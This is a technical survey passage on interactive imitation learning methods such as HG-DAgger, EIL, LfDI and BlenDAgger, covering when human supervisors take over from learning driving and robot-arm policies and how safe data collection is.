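*Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, by Yuchen Cui and colleagues, put people behind the wheel. Their method, UAIL, ignores the discrepancy and hands control to the human when the novice has been uncertain for several time steps. At each step, dropout produces 20 actions, which the program sorts into bins. It then computes

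$$U = \left[\, \text{TD} \cdot H \cdot \text{VR} + \lambda\, \text{SD} \,\right]^2$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the 20 actions, which is high when they spread over many bins, and VR is the share outside the most common bin. SD is the actions' average distance from the most common action, TD is how much the distribution has changed since the previous step, and $\lambda$ is a weight. If the sum of $U$ over a short window exceeds a threshold, the human drives. Because TD multiplies two of the other terms, only SD raises the total when the car is uncertain but the distribution stays the same from one step to the next.

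Twelve people drove in the CARLA driving simulator under three conditions, for a total of two hours per condition. An infraction was a collision, a drift into the oncoming lane or a wheel on the kerb.

| Who controlled the car during collection | Infraction rate during collection | Novice's later success, same town | Novice's later success, new town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixture, 40% novice | 20.05% | 58% | 44% |
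| Human, with random disturbances | 19.54% | 73% | 51% |
| Human when uncertainty was high, otherwise novice | 13.83% | 74% | 61% |

This directly measures training-time safety with human experts, which the EnsembleDAgger experiments don't do. Infractions fell by about 30%, and the novice performed no worse. But Cui and colleagues don't report how much of the steering the novice did under the uncertainty rule. If people drove more of the time, some of the improvement came from that rather than from well-timed interventions. An infraction rate of nearly 14% is also still high.

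The median score was only 4% higher in a new town (0.820) than in the town the network had trained on (0.788), and unfamiliar weather raised it by only 3%. The score predicted infractions better than the plain standard deviation did, so it may detect difficult moments more than unfamiliar places.

Cui and colleagues also used the uncertainty estimate without letting the novice drive during data collection. They scored existing recordings of human driving and added those with the highest uncertainty to the training set. The resulting novice succeeded on 68% of tests in the familiar town and 51% in the new one, compared with 52% and 34% for a novice trained with the same amount of randomly chosen data. A good part of UAIL's benefit was therefore available without the risk of letting the novice drive to collect data.

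### When the networks agree on the wrong action

Every version of the doubt test depends on networks disagreeing where they are wrong. Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash (2023), in *DADAgger*, found cases where networks agreed but were wrong. Their method lets the novice control whole rollouts alone, then asks the expert to label only the fraction $\alpha$ of states with the highest variance, measured with dropout. This reduces the number of labels needed but offers no protection during collection.

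In a car-racing game with $\alpha = 0.2$, all five runs learned to complete a lap, compared with two of five when states were chosen at random. (For $\alpha = 0.1$, the paper's text and results table contradict each other.) When training started with no data, however, 30 of 50 rounds failed in much the same way. Haridas and colleagues suspect a loop in which the networks agree on a wrong action, the state gets no label, and the car repeats the mistake. EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy test would probably catch this error, whereas a rule that relies on doubt alone would give the novice control.

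The networks in an ensemble can also disagree in familiar states. If the expert sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, some networks may learn to go left and others right. *Diff-DAgger* (2024) reports that ensembles then indicate doubt in states that the data cover well. Networks trained on squared error can fail in a worse way, because the average of left and right minimises the error. They may all output this average and steer straight at the obstacle without disagreeing. Menda and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the expert mostly has a single preferred action.

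Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, therefore ignore actions and measure familiarity more literally, as the distance from the current state to its $K$-th nearest neighbour among the states the expert has labelled. They use this distance to choose which states to label after the novice has finished a rollout alone, not to decide who acts. The method also requires a sensible distance between states, which is easier to define for joint angles than for camera images.

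Setting $\chi$ from the expert's data doesn't guarantee a useful warning either. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) describes a threshold at a high quantile of the ensemble's variance on expert data. For one type of learner, the variance often stayed below that threshold during rollouts, so the signal hardly ever changed. The result depended on the type of policy and the states it visited. HG-DAgger, the next method in this line, sets $\chi$ using the moments when a human stepped in.

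### Blending instead of switching

A rule that hands control back and forth can itself be dangerous on a machine that has to keep its balance. Kobayashi (2026), in *CubeDAgger*, changed EnsembleDAgger in three ways to avoid sudden jumps in the commands. An extra term in training keeps each network's distance from the expert's action below the doubt threshold on the collected data, but above zero, so that the networks don't become identical. Slowly varying random noise replaces the usual jitter as a means of exploration. And instead of choosing between the expert and the novice, the robot executes a compromise:

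$$a^c = \arg\min_{c}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \lvert a_k - c\rvert^{p} + w_{K+1} \lvert a_{\text{exp}} - c\rvert^{p}$$

The exponent $p$ depends on how the proposals are distributed. For equally weighted proposals of 0.0, 0.1 and 0.8, $p$ near 1 gives the median, 0.1, $p = 2$ gives the mean, 0.3, and a very large $p$ gives the midpoint of the extremes, 0.4. The expert's weight $w_{K+1}$ rises as the networks' actions move away from the expert's. This matters because a compromise between passing on the left and passing on the right can be worse than either.

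Kobayashi compared the methods on three simulated robots with 21 random seeds each. With a permitted gap of 1 and a standard deviation of at most 0.1, close to the recommended settings, EnsembleDAgger caused large drops in the combined system's score. Tightening the gap to 0.1 kept the score high but made the trained novice less robust to disturbances. CubeDAgger produced the most robust novices, and its score during collection rarely fell below that of the expert's worst run.

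Kobayashi also tried EnsembleDAgger with a human expert on a real four-legged robot, which had to scoop up three balls with a net. Early in the rollouts, the novice kept control and moved wrongly. The expert had to exaggerate movements to regain control, presumably to exceed the permitted gap. The robot executed these movements abruptly and hit walls. As with the drone pilot in 2012, the exaggerated actions also became training labels.

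The doubt test should have stopped an untrained novice. One likely reason it didn't is that Kobayashi's ten networks shared all their layers except the last and started with no data. Untrained networks of this kind can agree because they all output values close to zero. Menda and colleagues instead began with an epoch in which only the expert was in control.

With CubeDAgger, the expert completed three trials of 30 one-minute rollouts and missed two of 270 balls. The trained novices scooped all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. Kobayashi ran only one trial with EnsembleDAgger and cut it short because it was too tiring for the expert. The comparison shows what can go wrong, but one trial is too few to show how often.

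### Agreement as a substitute for the expert

Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, kept both EnsembleDAgger tests, but when either fails, the expert acts and the networks learn from that action immediately instead of at the end of the epoch. In simulation, the better of their two network types roughly matched EnsembleDAgger's final reward on three walking robots. The other type earned 3,045 on the humanoid, where a standard EnsembleDAgger novice earned 8,039. These scores measure the finished novices. The program still computes the expert's action at every step.

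Their second idea removes the expert altogether. Each network sees only a random selection of the sensors, so a broken sensor affects some networks and leaves the others alone. Every network outputs an action and a variance, and the program combines them one at a time. If the combined variance so far is $\bar{\sigma}^2$ and the next network's is $\sigma_n^2$, the combined action moves towards that network's action by the fraction

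$$k_n = \frac{\bar{\sigma}^2}{\bar{\sigma}^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

Suppose one network proposes 0.1 with variance 0.01 and another proposes 0.9 with variance 0.09. Then $k_n = 0.1$ and the result is 0.18, close to the lower-variance proposal, whereas a plain average would give 0.5. The result is the training label for all the networks, including the high-variance ones.

Lemmel and colleagues shifted one joint reading of a simulated four-legged robot, which left every version unable to walk. Over 100 episodes of retraining, ensembles whose networks each received 50% or 70% of the sensor readings recovered to nearly their original performance. An ensemble whose networks received all the readings did not recover, because the fault corrupted the input to all its networks at once.

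This works only if the outputs of the networks that depend on the faulty sensor also have high variance. If those outputs are wrong but have low variance, the label will be wrong, and retraining spreads the error to the healthy networks. Nothing checks the robot's actions while it relearns. In a simulator, a collapsed robot starts the next episode on its feet, but a real one would have to withstand the falls until it could walk again.

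## HG-DAgger: a human decides when to take over (2018 to 2019)

EnsembleDAgger needs an expert action at every time step, which a program can supply more easily than a person. Kelly and colleagues designed HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) for human experts. The human watches the novice drive, takes over when the car seems in danger, and decides when to hand control back.

### Steering a car that only sometimes responds

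People steer by turning the wheel, seeing how the car moves and adjusting. With $\beta = 0$, DAgger gives the human no such feedback, and the drone pilot in the 2012 experiment by Ross and colleagues turned too sharply as a result.

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) measured the problem with ten people who taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each person first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more and, separately, used a mouse to label 40 of the robot's own attempts while watching a half-speed video. Policies trained on 60 demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for policies trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 labelled attempts.

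Part of that gap may have arisen because the robot's own attempts led to awkward positions that called for harder manoeuvres. Laskey and colleagues therefore asked five of the participants to control the robot again and then reproduce their own actions through the labelling interface. The correlation between the two sets of actions was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm, where 1 would be a perfect match. The switch from controller to mouse may explain part of the mismatch, but the participants were clearly poor at labelling their own actions.

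With $\beta$ above zero, the human's actions sometimes take effect. In the experiments by Kelly and colleagues, $\beta$ started at 0.85 and fell by 15% after each epoch, reaching 0.44 in the fifth. At that value, the human keeps control for an average of 1.8 time steps before the novice's action takes over. The steering seems to respond late, which the paper calls *perceived actuator lag*. A driver who senses this loss of control tends to turn harder. Similar overcorrections by a pilot can make an aircraft swing from side to side. Over time, the driver may adapt to the strange steering, and the novice then copies a style that the driver wouldn't use in a normal car.

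Frequent switching between two controllers can make errors grow, even if each controller works well alone. Suppose a simplified car's state is its offset from the lane's centre and its heading error, in arbitrary units. Controller A removes the offset but turns a heading error of $y$ into a new offset of $2y$. Controller B removes the heading error but turns an offset of $x$ into a new heading error of $2x$. Either controller alone brings both errors to zero within two steps. If they alternate at every step, starting with B and an offset of 1, the car gets a heading error of 2, then an offset of 4, then a heading error of 8. If each controller kept control for two steps at a time, both errors would reach zero.

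Raising $\beta$ would ease these problems only by making DAgger more like behaviour cloning. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) call it unrealistic to use DAgger's random switching with a real person at all.

### The novice drives until the human steps in

HG-DAgger works as follows:

1. The human drives, and the novice learns from the recording by behaviour cloning.
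2. The novice drives while the human watches.
3. When the human judges that the car has entered an unsafe state, they take over and drive it back to a safe one. A computer logs the novice's doubt at the moment of takeover and then records the human's action at every step until the human returns control.
4. At the end of the epoch, the recorded actions and the matching observations join the dataset. The novice retrains on all of it, and the next epoch starts at step 2.

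In symbols, the combined system in epoch $i$ is

$$\pi_i(s) = g(s)\,\pi^*(s) + (1 - g(s))\,\hat{\pi}_i(o)$$

where $o$ is the novice's observation of state $s$, and $g(s)$ is 1 outside the permitted set and 0 inside it. This is DAgger's formula with a human's judgement in place of the coin toss. Nobody has to define the permitted set in advance, because it consists of whatever states the human considers safe. The novice never asks for help, as it does in some later methods.

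The human now gives every label while driving, but the dataset leaves out the stretches in which the novice drives, including near misses that the human let pass. DAgger's theorem assumes labels for all the states the novice reaches, so it doesn't directly apply. Kelly and colleagues expect the novice to learn the normal path from the first recordings and the way back to it from the takeovers. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, object that a novice is likely to repeat a mistake in the states that follow it. HG-DAgger corrects only the states in which the human intervened, so the human may have to make much the same correction several times.

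The method is still in use. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a clothes-folding robot that learns this way. The human takes full control during a takeover, and only takeovers provide labels. The paper uses the frequency of takeovers to judge whether the robot needs more data. That frequency also depends on the supervisor, since a tired or inattentive one will step in less often.

### A doubt threshold from the moments of takeover

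EnsembleDAgger gives no method for choosing its doubt threshold $\chi$. Kelly and colleagues, who write this threshold as $\tau$, calculate it from the human's takeovers. Their novice is also an ensemble, and its doubt is a single number that combines the variances of the networks' steering and speed commands. They log this number at each takeover and, after the last epoch, set $\chi$ to the mean of the final quarter of the logged values. Later takeovers are more relevant because they involve novices that resemble the finished one, but using too few of them would make the average unreliable.

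Suppose the log contains eight values, in this order: 0.09, 0.02, 0.07, 0.05, 0.06, 0.03, 0.05, 0.03. The final quarter is the last two, so

$$\chi = \frac{0.05 + 0.03}{2} = 0.04$$

A state with a doubt of 0.035 then falls inside the *estimated permitted set*, and a state with a doubt of 0.05 falls outside it. (The formula printed in the paper has a slip in its range. Taken literally, it adds the last three values and divides by two, which gives 0.055 and would admit both states.)

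Because the threshold is the mean of the values in the final quarter, at least one of those values lies below it unless they are all equal. The estimated permitted set can therefore include states in which the human saw danger. For example, the human made the last takeover at a doubt of 0.03, which is below the threshold. Using the lowest value would be more cautious. If doubt rises as the car gets into trouble, a supervisor who waits longer to step in also logs higher values and gets a looser threshold.

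In HG-DAgger, the human decides who drives throughout data collection, and the threshold $\chi$ is used only to assess the novice after training. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a car could later use $\chi$ to decide when to hand control to a more cautious controller, but they didn't test this.

### Weaving between stationary cars

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behaviour cloning on a one-way road with two lanes, each 3 metres wide. Stationary cars stood about 30 metres apart in randomly chosen lanes, and the novice had to weave between them. It set the steering angle and speed based on seven numbers: the car's position, heading and speed, its distances to both edges of its lane, and its distances to the next obstacle in each lane.

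All three methods started from the same novice, which was trained to imitate 10,000 of the human's actions. They then added about 2,000 labels per epoch for five epochs, except that HG-DAgger added fewer in the last epoch because the novice seldom needed a takeover by then.

In simulation, each new novice drove the same eight obstacle layouts. HG-DAgger's novices improved faster and more steadily than the others in both collisions and road departures (when the car's centre of mass leaves the road). DAgger's novices became erratic in the later epochs. The paper suggests that perceived lag began to degrade the human's labels as $\beta$ fell. The timing fits, but nobody measured label quality, and the novice's growing share of the driving also changed which states the data came from.

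The comparison is based on the number of labels rather than driving time. DAgger labels every step, so 2,000 labels take 2,000 steps of driving. If the human in HG-DAgger drives a fifth of the time, 2,000 labels take 10,000 steps, and the novice is in control for 8,000 of them. HG-DAgger learns more per label, but it doesn't necessarily require less supervision or reduce exposure to the novice's mistakes.

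The team also tested whether the learned threshold separates safer states from riskier ones. They started the finished novice in simulated states inside and outside the estimated permitted set and let it drive alone:

| Start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the set | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Outside the set | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

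Collisions were about 12 times rarer, and road departures about 20 times rarer, when the car started inside the set. Kelly and colleagues restricted both groups to moderate speeds and headings so that the outside group wouldn't consist of hopeless cases. However, the starting positions spanned 12 metres across a road only 6 metres wide. If more of the outside group started off the road, that accounts for part of the difference.

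A second test used maps of 40 random layouts, marking each point as permitted or not according to the novice's doubt and comparing the result with where the road was free. The learned threshold was close to the best possible on every measure of accuracy. A somewhat higher threshold marked dangerous areas as safe, and a lower one ruled out safe areas. The paper acknowledges that a free point isn't always safe, because a car on open road may already be unable to stop in time. The novice also received the distances to obstacles and lane edges as direct inputs, and its doubt may track hazards less well when the novice has to find them in a camera image.

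### About a kilometre on a real car

The team ran the road test in an MG car with lidar and precise positioning, but the road layout and the obstacle cars existed only in simulation. The expert could see both and drove with a second steering wheel and set of pedals. The expert took control from the novice by turning that wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. A separate safety driver monitored the car throughout training and testing.

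The finished novices drove five fixed obstacle layouts:

| Training method | Collisions | Road departures | Distance from the human's pattern of steering angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.117 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.106 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

The reported rates imply that the first two novices each drove about a kilometre. A policy that averages one collision per kilometre would complete about 37% of such drives without one, so HG-DAgger's clean record is only weak evidence that it beats DAgger. The contrast with cloning's six departures is stronger evidence, although one faulty habit could have caused several of them. Kelly and colleagues warn that the data are too limited for firm statistical conclusions and treat the results as a reason for further tests on real cars.

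### Does the human need undivided control?

HG-DAgger assumes that people give better labels when they have full control. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *BlenDAgger* that sharing control can work better. The human still decides when to step in, but the robot then executes a blend of the human's action $a_{\text{exp}}$ and the novice's action $a_{\text{nov}}$, $(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{exp}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{nov}}$. The novice's share $\alpha$ shrinks when the two actions point in different directions, when the robot is in an unfamiliar state, or when the human pushes the control hard. For experienced demonstrators, $\alpha$ averaged 0.50.

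After five rounds of data collection, a real robot trained with blending stowed a can in a cupboard in 70% of 20 tests, compared with 40% for HG-DAgger. For scooping almonds into a bag, the success rates were 50% and 15%. Blending also made the robot's movements 57% smoother at the start and end of takeovers. Both demonstrators had co-written the paper, so it is unclear how well others would do. In a separate study, 14 people with little robot experience worked faster with blending but didn't find it smoother. The study found no clear difference in how often they completed the task during data collection.

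These results don't justify DAgger's random switching between the human and the learned policy. With blending, the robot typically matched the human's intended movement within 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds under full human control. The human could therefore feel the robot respond, which may matter more than having sole control.

### Safety depends on the person watching

The 2018 results cover how well the novices drove after training. Kelly and colleagues argue that data collection is safe because the human will intervene in time, but they don't report how many collisions or road departures occurred during it. They accept that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise an unsafe state and react to it.

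The worse the novice steers, the less time the human has to take over. The lane-keeping car took about two seconds to reach the line when it was one degree off course. At three degrees it would take 0.7 seconds. A driver who needs one second to notice and turn the wheel can keep the car in its lane at one degree but not at three.

Two later studies counted crashes while a real person supervised HG-DAgger in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with traffic and obstacles. Peng and colleagues ran one, and Li, Peng and Zhou reported the other in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022). For comparison, the table includes TD3, a reinforcement learning method that runs without a supervisor.

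| Who drove during collection | Steps | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Trained novice's later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone (Peng and colleagues) | 30,000 | 39 | 1.3 | 7% (behaviour cloning) |
| HG-DAgger (Peng and colleagues) | 51,000 | 56 | 1.1 | 4.5% |
| HG-DAgger (Li and colleagues) | 50,000 | 38 | 0.8 | 4% |
| TD3 (Peng and colleagues) | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 1.7 | 70% |

Under HG-DAgger, the combined system crashed about as often per step as the human did alone. This is the best direct evidence that a human gate can keep data collection as safe as the expert's own driving. But the figures don't isolate the risk of letting the novice drive, because the human supplied 76% of the steps in the study by Peng and colleagues, and that share may include an initial batch of pure demonstrations. Li and colleagues ran HG-DAgger only once, with one person. Both papers stress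 how few crashes occur in total under human supervision, but much of the difference from TD3 arises because TD3 took more steps. Per step, TD3 crashed only about one and a half to two times as often.

Safe data collection didn't produce a good driver here either. The novices reached their destination in fewer than 5% of tests. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small number of takeovers, which have too little influence on training unless their data is given extra weight. Results were better in the CARLA simulator, where Peng and colleagues report 47% success for HG-DAgger and 20% for behaviour cloning.

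Supervision is also tiring. People rated HG-DAgger 3.2 and the new method of Peng and colleagues 4.7 on a five-point scale where lower scores mean more stress. Typical causes of stress were jittery driving and sudden moves that required an instant reaction. The same paper lists the assumption that the human stays attentive throughout training as one of its limitations. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) also notes that human gating reduces unnecessary interventions but still requires someone to watch the robot continuously.

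The supervisor also has to judge where the novice is heading, because a car in a safe position can already be on course for a crash. Cai and colleagues make this easier by displaying a forecast of the novice's path on the screen, so that the supervisor can take over before the car reaches the danger.

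## Learning from takeovers that come late or abruptly (2020 to 2026)

HG-DAgger trains only on the human's actions during a takeover. If the lane-keeping car drives alone for 20 seconds and the human then takes over for 3, HG-DAgger uses 30 of the 230 time steps. The other 200 are also informative, because the human was watching the novice drive and chose when to step in. The human found most of those steps acceptable, and the last few led to a state that the human did not accept. Several methods since 2020 also learn from these steps, so they must assume something about how promptly the human reacts.

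### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), sort the steps around each takeover into three groups:

- *Good enough*: the novice's steps well before the takeover. The human might have acted differently but saw no reason to step in.
- *Bad*: the novice's last steps before the takeover.
- *Corrections*: the human's own steps.

Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), trains a function $Q_\theta(s,a)$ that gives every action in every state a cost, and the novice picks the action with the lowest cost. They call it a value function, although it doesn't have to predict future costs, only to satisfy three constraints. Good-enough steps must cost at most some threshold $B$, bad steps must cost more than $B$, and in a correction the human's action must cost less than any alternative. The loss adds up the violations:

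$$\sum_{\text{good}} \max(0,\, Q_\theta - B) \;+ \sum_{\text{bad}} \max(0,\, B - Q_\theta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{corrections}} \sum_{a'} \max\big(0,\, Q_\theta(s,a_{\text{exp}}) - Q_\theta(s,a')\big)$$

Take $B = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, the values in their experiments. A good-enough step with a cost of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the loss, and a bad step with a cost of −0.2 adds 0.2. Suppose the human corrects the car by steering left, and the costs are 0.5 for left, 0.1 for straight and 0.9 for right. Left should be cheapest but costs 0.4 more than straight, so this step adds 0.4. (Taken literally, the formula has a loophole, because a cost of zero for everything makes the loss zero. A working program has to rule that out, for instance by requiring a margin.)

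With only the last term, EIL becomes HG-DAgger. Spencer and colleagues prove a guarantee for each version, using the same no-regret argument as DAgger. HG-DAgger's guarantee covers only the states that follow a takeover, so a novice could copy every recovery perfectly and still repeatedly drift to the edge of the road. EIL's guarantee also covers the driving before the takeover.

They tested EIL on a car one-tenth of normal size, which chose among 64 short planned paths. The last 15 steps before each takeover, about 3 metres of driving, counted as bad. In simulation, EIL needed fewer steps than HG-DAgger, DAgger or behaviour cloning. On the real car, with a human supervisor and a sharp right turn, the results were less clear:

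| Method | Human's steps until the novice stopped colliding | All steps until then | Jerkiness of the final novice's steering | Its average distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Not reached in 1,680 | Not reached in 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

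Spencer and colleagues write that their experiments on a real car confirmed the simulation results, but on the car EIL needed more steps than HG-DAgger. The novice drove 809 steps under EIL before it stopped colliding, compared with 337 under HG-DAgger, so a partly trained novice controlled the car for more than twice as long. The researchers don't count the collisions during training. EIL's advantage was smoother steering, whereas HG-DAgger's novice wove from side to side, probably because most of its data were abrupt recoveries.

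EIL's labels also depend on how strict the supervisor is. In simulation, a moderate threshold for stepping in worked best. A supervisor who stepped in at the slightest flaw produced data much like behaviour cloning's, while one who almost never stepped in taught the novice very little. The longer journal version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), adds a car-racing game in which a program supervised inconsistently, scoring similar-looking states very differently. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, but then both stopped improving. The paper suggests that a beginner might supervise with similar inconsistency.

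### Penalties and weights

EIL's designer has to decide how many steps before a takeover count as bad. RLIF, introduced in 2023 by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, leaves this to reinforcement learning. According to *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), RLIF treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, and the novice learns to avoid takeovers.

Suppose the reward is −1 when a takeover starts and 0 otherwise, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5%. An action that leads to a takeover 8 steps later then has a value of $-0.95^8 \approx -0.66$, and one that leads to a takeover 40 steps later has a value of about −0.13. The penalty shrinks gradually for actions further from the takeover, rather than applying only within a fixed number of steps. A different steering action in the same state gets a higher value if it leads to fewer takeovers.

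RLIF depends on the human intervening at the right time, but the corrections don't have to be good. That helps, because people's corrections are often poor. In an experiment in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote-controlling robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. Depending on the case, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

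According to VentureBeat's *New reinforcement learning method uses human cues to correct its mistakes*, RLIF did two to three times as well as the best DAgger variants in simulation, and five times as well when the interventions were poor. These figures measure task performance, not safety. The article also says that RLIF needs a lot of data, which on a real robot means more time with a partly trained novice in control. The penalty also depends on the supervisor's attention, because a novice that crashes before anyone steps in gets no penalty unless the designer adds one for crashes.

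Other methods keep ordinary imitation and change how much each step counts. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) gives extra weight to takeovers. The reasoning is that people tend to step in when a robot arm has trouble entering a tight stage of a task, and to let go once it is through. Smith and colleagues used this weighting in the simulated part of their BlenDAgger experiments, where half of the training samples came from takeovers. If takeovers make up 10% of the steps, each takeover step counts nine times as much as any other.

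Sirius (2022), a system for robots that are already at work, also weights steps by their position relative to a takeover. It treats a takeover both as a correction and as evidence of how far the human trusts the robot, so corrections get a high weight and the steps that led up to them a low one. A low weight only stops the novice from copying those steps, whereas EIL pushes the novice away from them. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) model when people decide to intervene, so that steps without a takeover also provide training data. They report that a handful of interventions can then be enough to learn a policy.

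### When the human steps in late

Suppose the car is travelling down the middle of its lane at 5 metres per second when the novice turns it five degrees to the left. The human should take over at once but does so 0.8 seconds late. By then the car has travelled 4 metres and is about 35 centimetres off-centre. At ten decisions per second, the novice takes eight steps between the mistake and the first correction. HG-DAgger learns to recover from 35 centimetres off-centre, but it has no label for the state in which the novice made the wrong turn.

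A fixed window before the takeover doesn't solve this. If EIL marks the last 5 steps as bad, it counts the three before them as good enough, including the turn. If it marks the last 30, it includes the turn but also marks 22 steps of harmless driving as bad. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) tested both window lengths in driving simulators. Marking all 30 steps as bad worked poorly, and so did counting every unmarked step as good.

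Their own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), asks the human how late each takeover was. People are bad at giving exact numbers, so there are only four levels, and the human can assign them after the drive:

| Level | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | The novice has made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation |
| 2 | The novice has made a serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within 10 steps |
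| 3 | The run will end unless the human acts immediately |
| 4 | The car has crashed, or the human can no longer prevent it |

LfDI then learns a cost $c(s,a)$ for every action by comparing stretches of driving. It assumes that the human steps in once the total cost of the last 30 steps exceeds the human's tolerance at the time, and that the level measures this tolerance. A stretch that ended in a level 3 takeover must therefore have had a higher total cost than one the human let pass with a tolerance of 2 or 3. A stretch that ended in a level 1 takeover can't be ranked against one that passed with a tolerance of 3, because either could have had the higher total cost.

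If $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the estimated total costs of two stretches, the model's probability that stretch $i$ is the worse one is

$$P(i \text{ worse than } j) = \frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i} + e^{C_j}}$$

With totals of 2 and 1, this is 0.73. If $i$ was the worse stretch, training pushes the totals further apart. It should end up assigning a low cost to actions that also appear in many harmless stretches and a high cost to those that appear mainly before takeovers.

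These rankings alone did not constrain $c$ tightly enough, so LfDI also adds random noise to the human's actions and trains $c$ to match the size of the noise. Without this step, 99% of test drives on a simulated highway failed. In the last stage, the novice learns to copy the human's corrections and to choose actions with low $c$ in every state, including those without a label.

Zhu and colleagues compared the methods with human supervision in three simulated driving tasks. A drive failed if the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

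| Task | HG-DAgger | EIL | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-lane highway | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Left turn at an intersection | 45% | 44% | 40% |

On the highway, LfDI's novice also travelled almost twice as far as HG-DAgger's, while driving about 5% slower. The highway task had the most data, with more than 2,200 takeovers. At the intersection, the gap between LfDI and HG-DAgger was only slightly larger than one standard deviation, and both completed the turn about equally often.

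Some of LfDI's improvement came from extra unsupervised drives, in which the novice could crash freely and every failure automatically counted as level 4. Without these drives, LfDI failed 50% of highway tests instead of 34%, which is still much better than HG-DAgger. The best result therefore depends on data nobody could safely collect on a real road.

During collection, Zhu and colleagues gave the human a target level of tolerance, which they raised as the novice improved. The failure rate rose to 58% when they used this target as the label instead of the human's own judgement. The rising target accounts for some of the delay in taking over, but on several occasions the human failed to react in time or waited to see whether the car would recover, and in some cases took over too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues don't count these crashes. HG-DAgger's claim to safety during training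 assumes that the human takes over in time.

One experiment isolated the effect of delay by training plain HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data with low, average and high delay. The robot was a simulated humanoid, which is too hard for a person to control, so a program served as the expert. The average reward was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay. Runs also ended early about three times as often with high delay as with low delay. LfDI raised the reward on the high-delay data to 3,863, recovering a little under two-thirds of the reward lost to high delay, but plain HG-DAgger with low delay still produced a better novice.

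### Softer handovers

Even a prompt takeover can be abrupt. If the novice is moving a robot arm to the right at 10 centimetres per second and the human pushes it left at the same speed, the commanded velocity changes by 20 centimetres per second in a single step. Near a glass or someone's hand, that jerk is a hazard, and it also becomes part of the training data.

CR-DAgger (short for Compliant Residual DAgger, 2025) avoids the switch. The novice keeps running while the human pushes on the robot, and the robot gives way to the force. Smith and colleagues describe this as combining human and robot through force instead of through commands. A *residual* policy learns only the difference between what the original policy does and what it should do:

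$$a = \hat{\pi}(o) + \hat{\pi}_{\text{res}}(o)$$

If the original policy moves the arm 2 centimetres to the right and the human's push shortens this to 1.5, the residual to learn is half a centimetre to the left. Small corrections like this suit tasks such as inserting a part, where the robot is nearly right. A compliant robot also presses less hard when it hits something. But a person who corrects the robot by hand has to stand within its reach, and a small residual may not be enough if the original policy is heading in completely the wrong direction.

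BlenDAgger mixes the two commands instead. Besides being smoother, its takeovers were about 14% closer than HG-DAgger's to movements already in the training data. With data from inexperienced users, the almond-scooping robot improved under BlenDAgger, whereas under HG-DAgger its success rate dropped to zero. The amount of mixing matters for control. On a simulated coffee-making task, Smith and colleagues compared BlenDAgger's adjustable mix with a fixed one that always gave human and novice half each:

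| Control during takeovers | Success after three rounds | Time until the robot followed the human's command |
|---|---|---|
| Human only (HG-DAgger) | 5% | 0.15 s |
| Fixed half-and-half mix | 15% | 1.15 s |
| Adjustable mix (BlenDAgger) | 27% | 0.20 s |

An arm moving at 10 centimetres per second travels more than 11 centimetres in 1.15 seconds, which could be too far if the human is trying to stop a collision. The fixed mix trained a better novice than HG-DAgger but would have been worse in an emergency. Response time is the closest the experiments came to measuring safety. Smith and colleagues didn't measure collisions, contact forces or damage, so it is an open question whether blended takeovers are safer as well as smoother.

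### Corrections for a large robot model

*DeMaVLA* uses human takeovers at a much larger scale, to train a two-armed robot that folds clothes. The novice is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It has 6.6 billion parameters and first learned from about 5,000 hours of recorded demonstrations. As in HG-DAgger, it then learns from takeovers by an operator, who steps in when the robot gets into an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor state.

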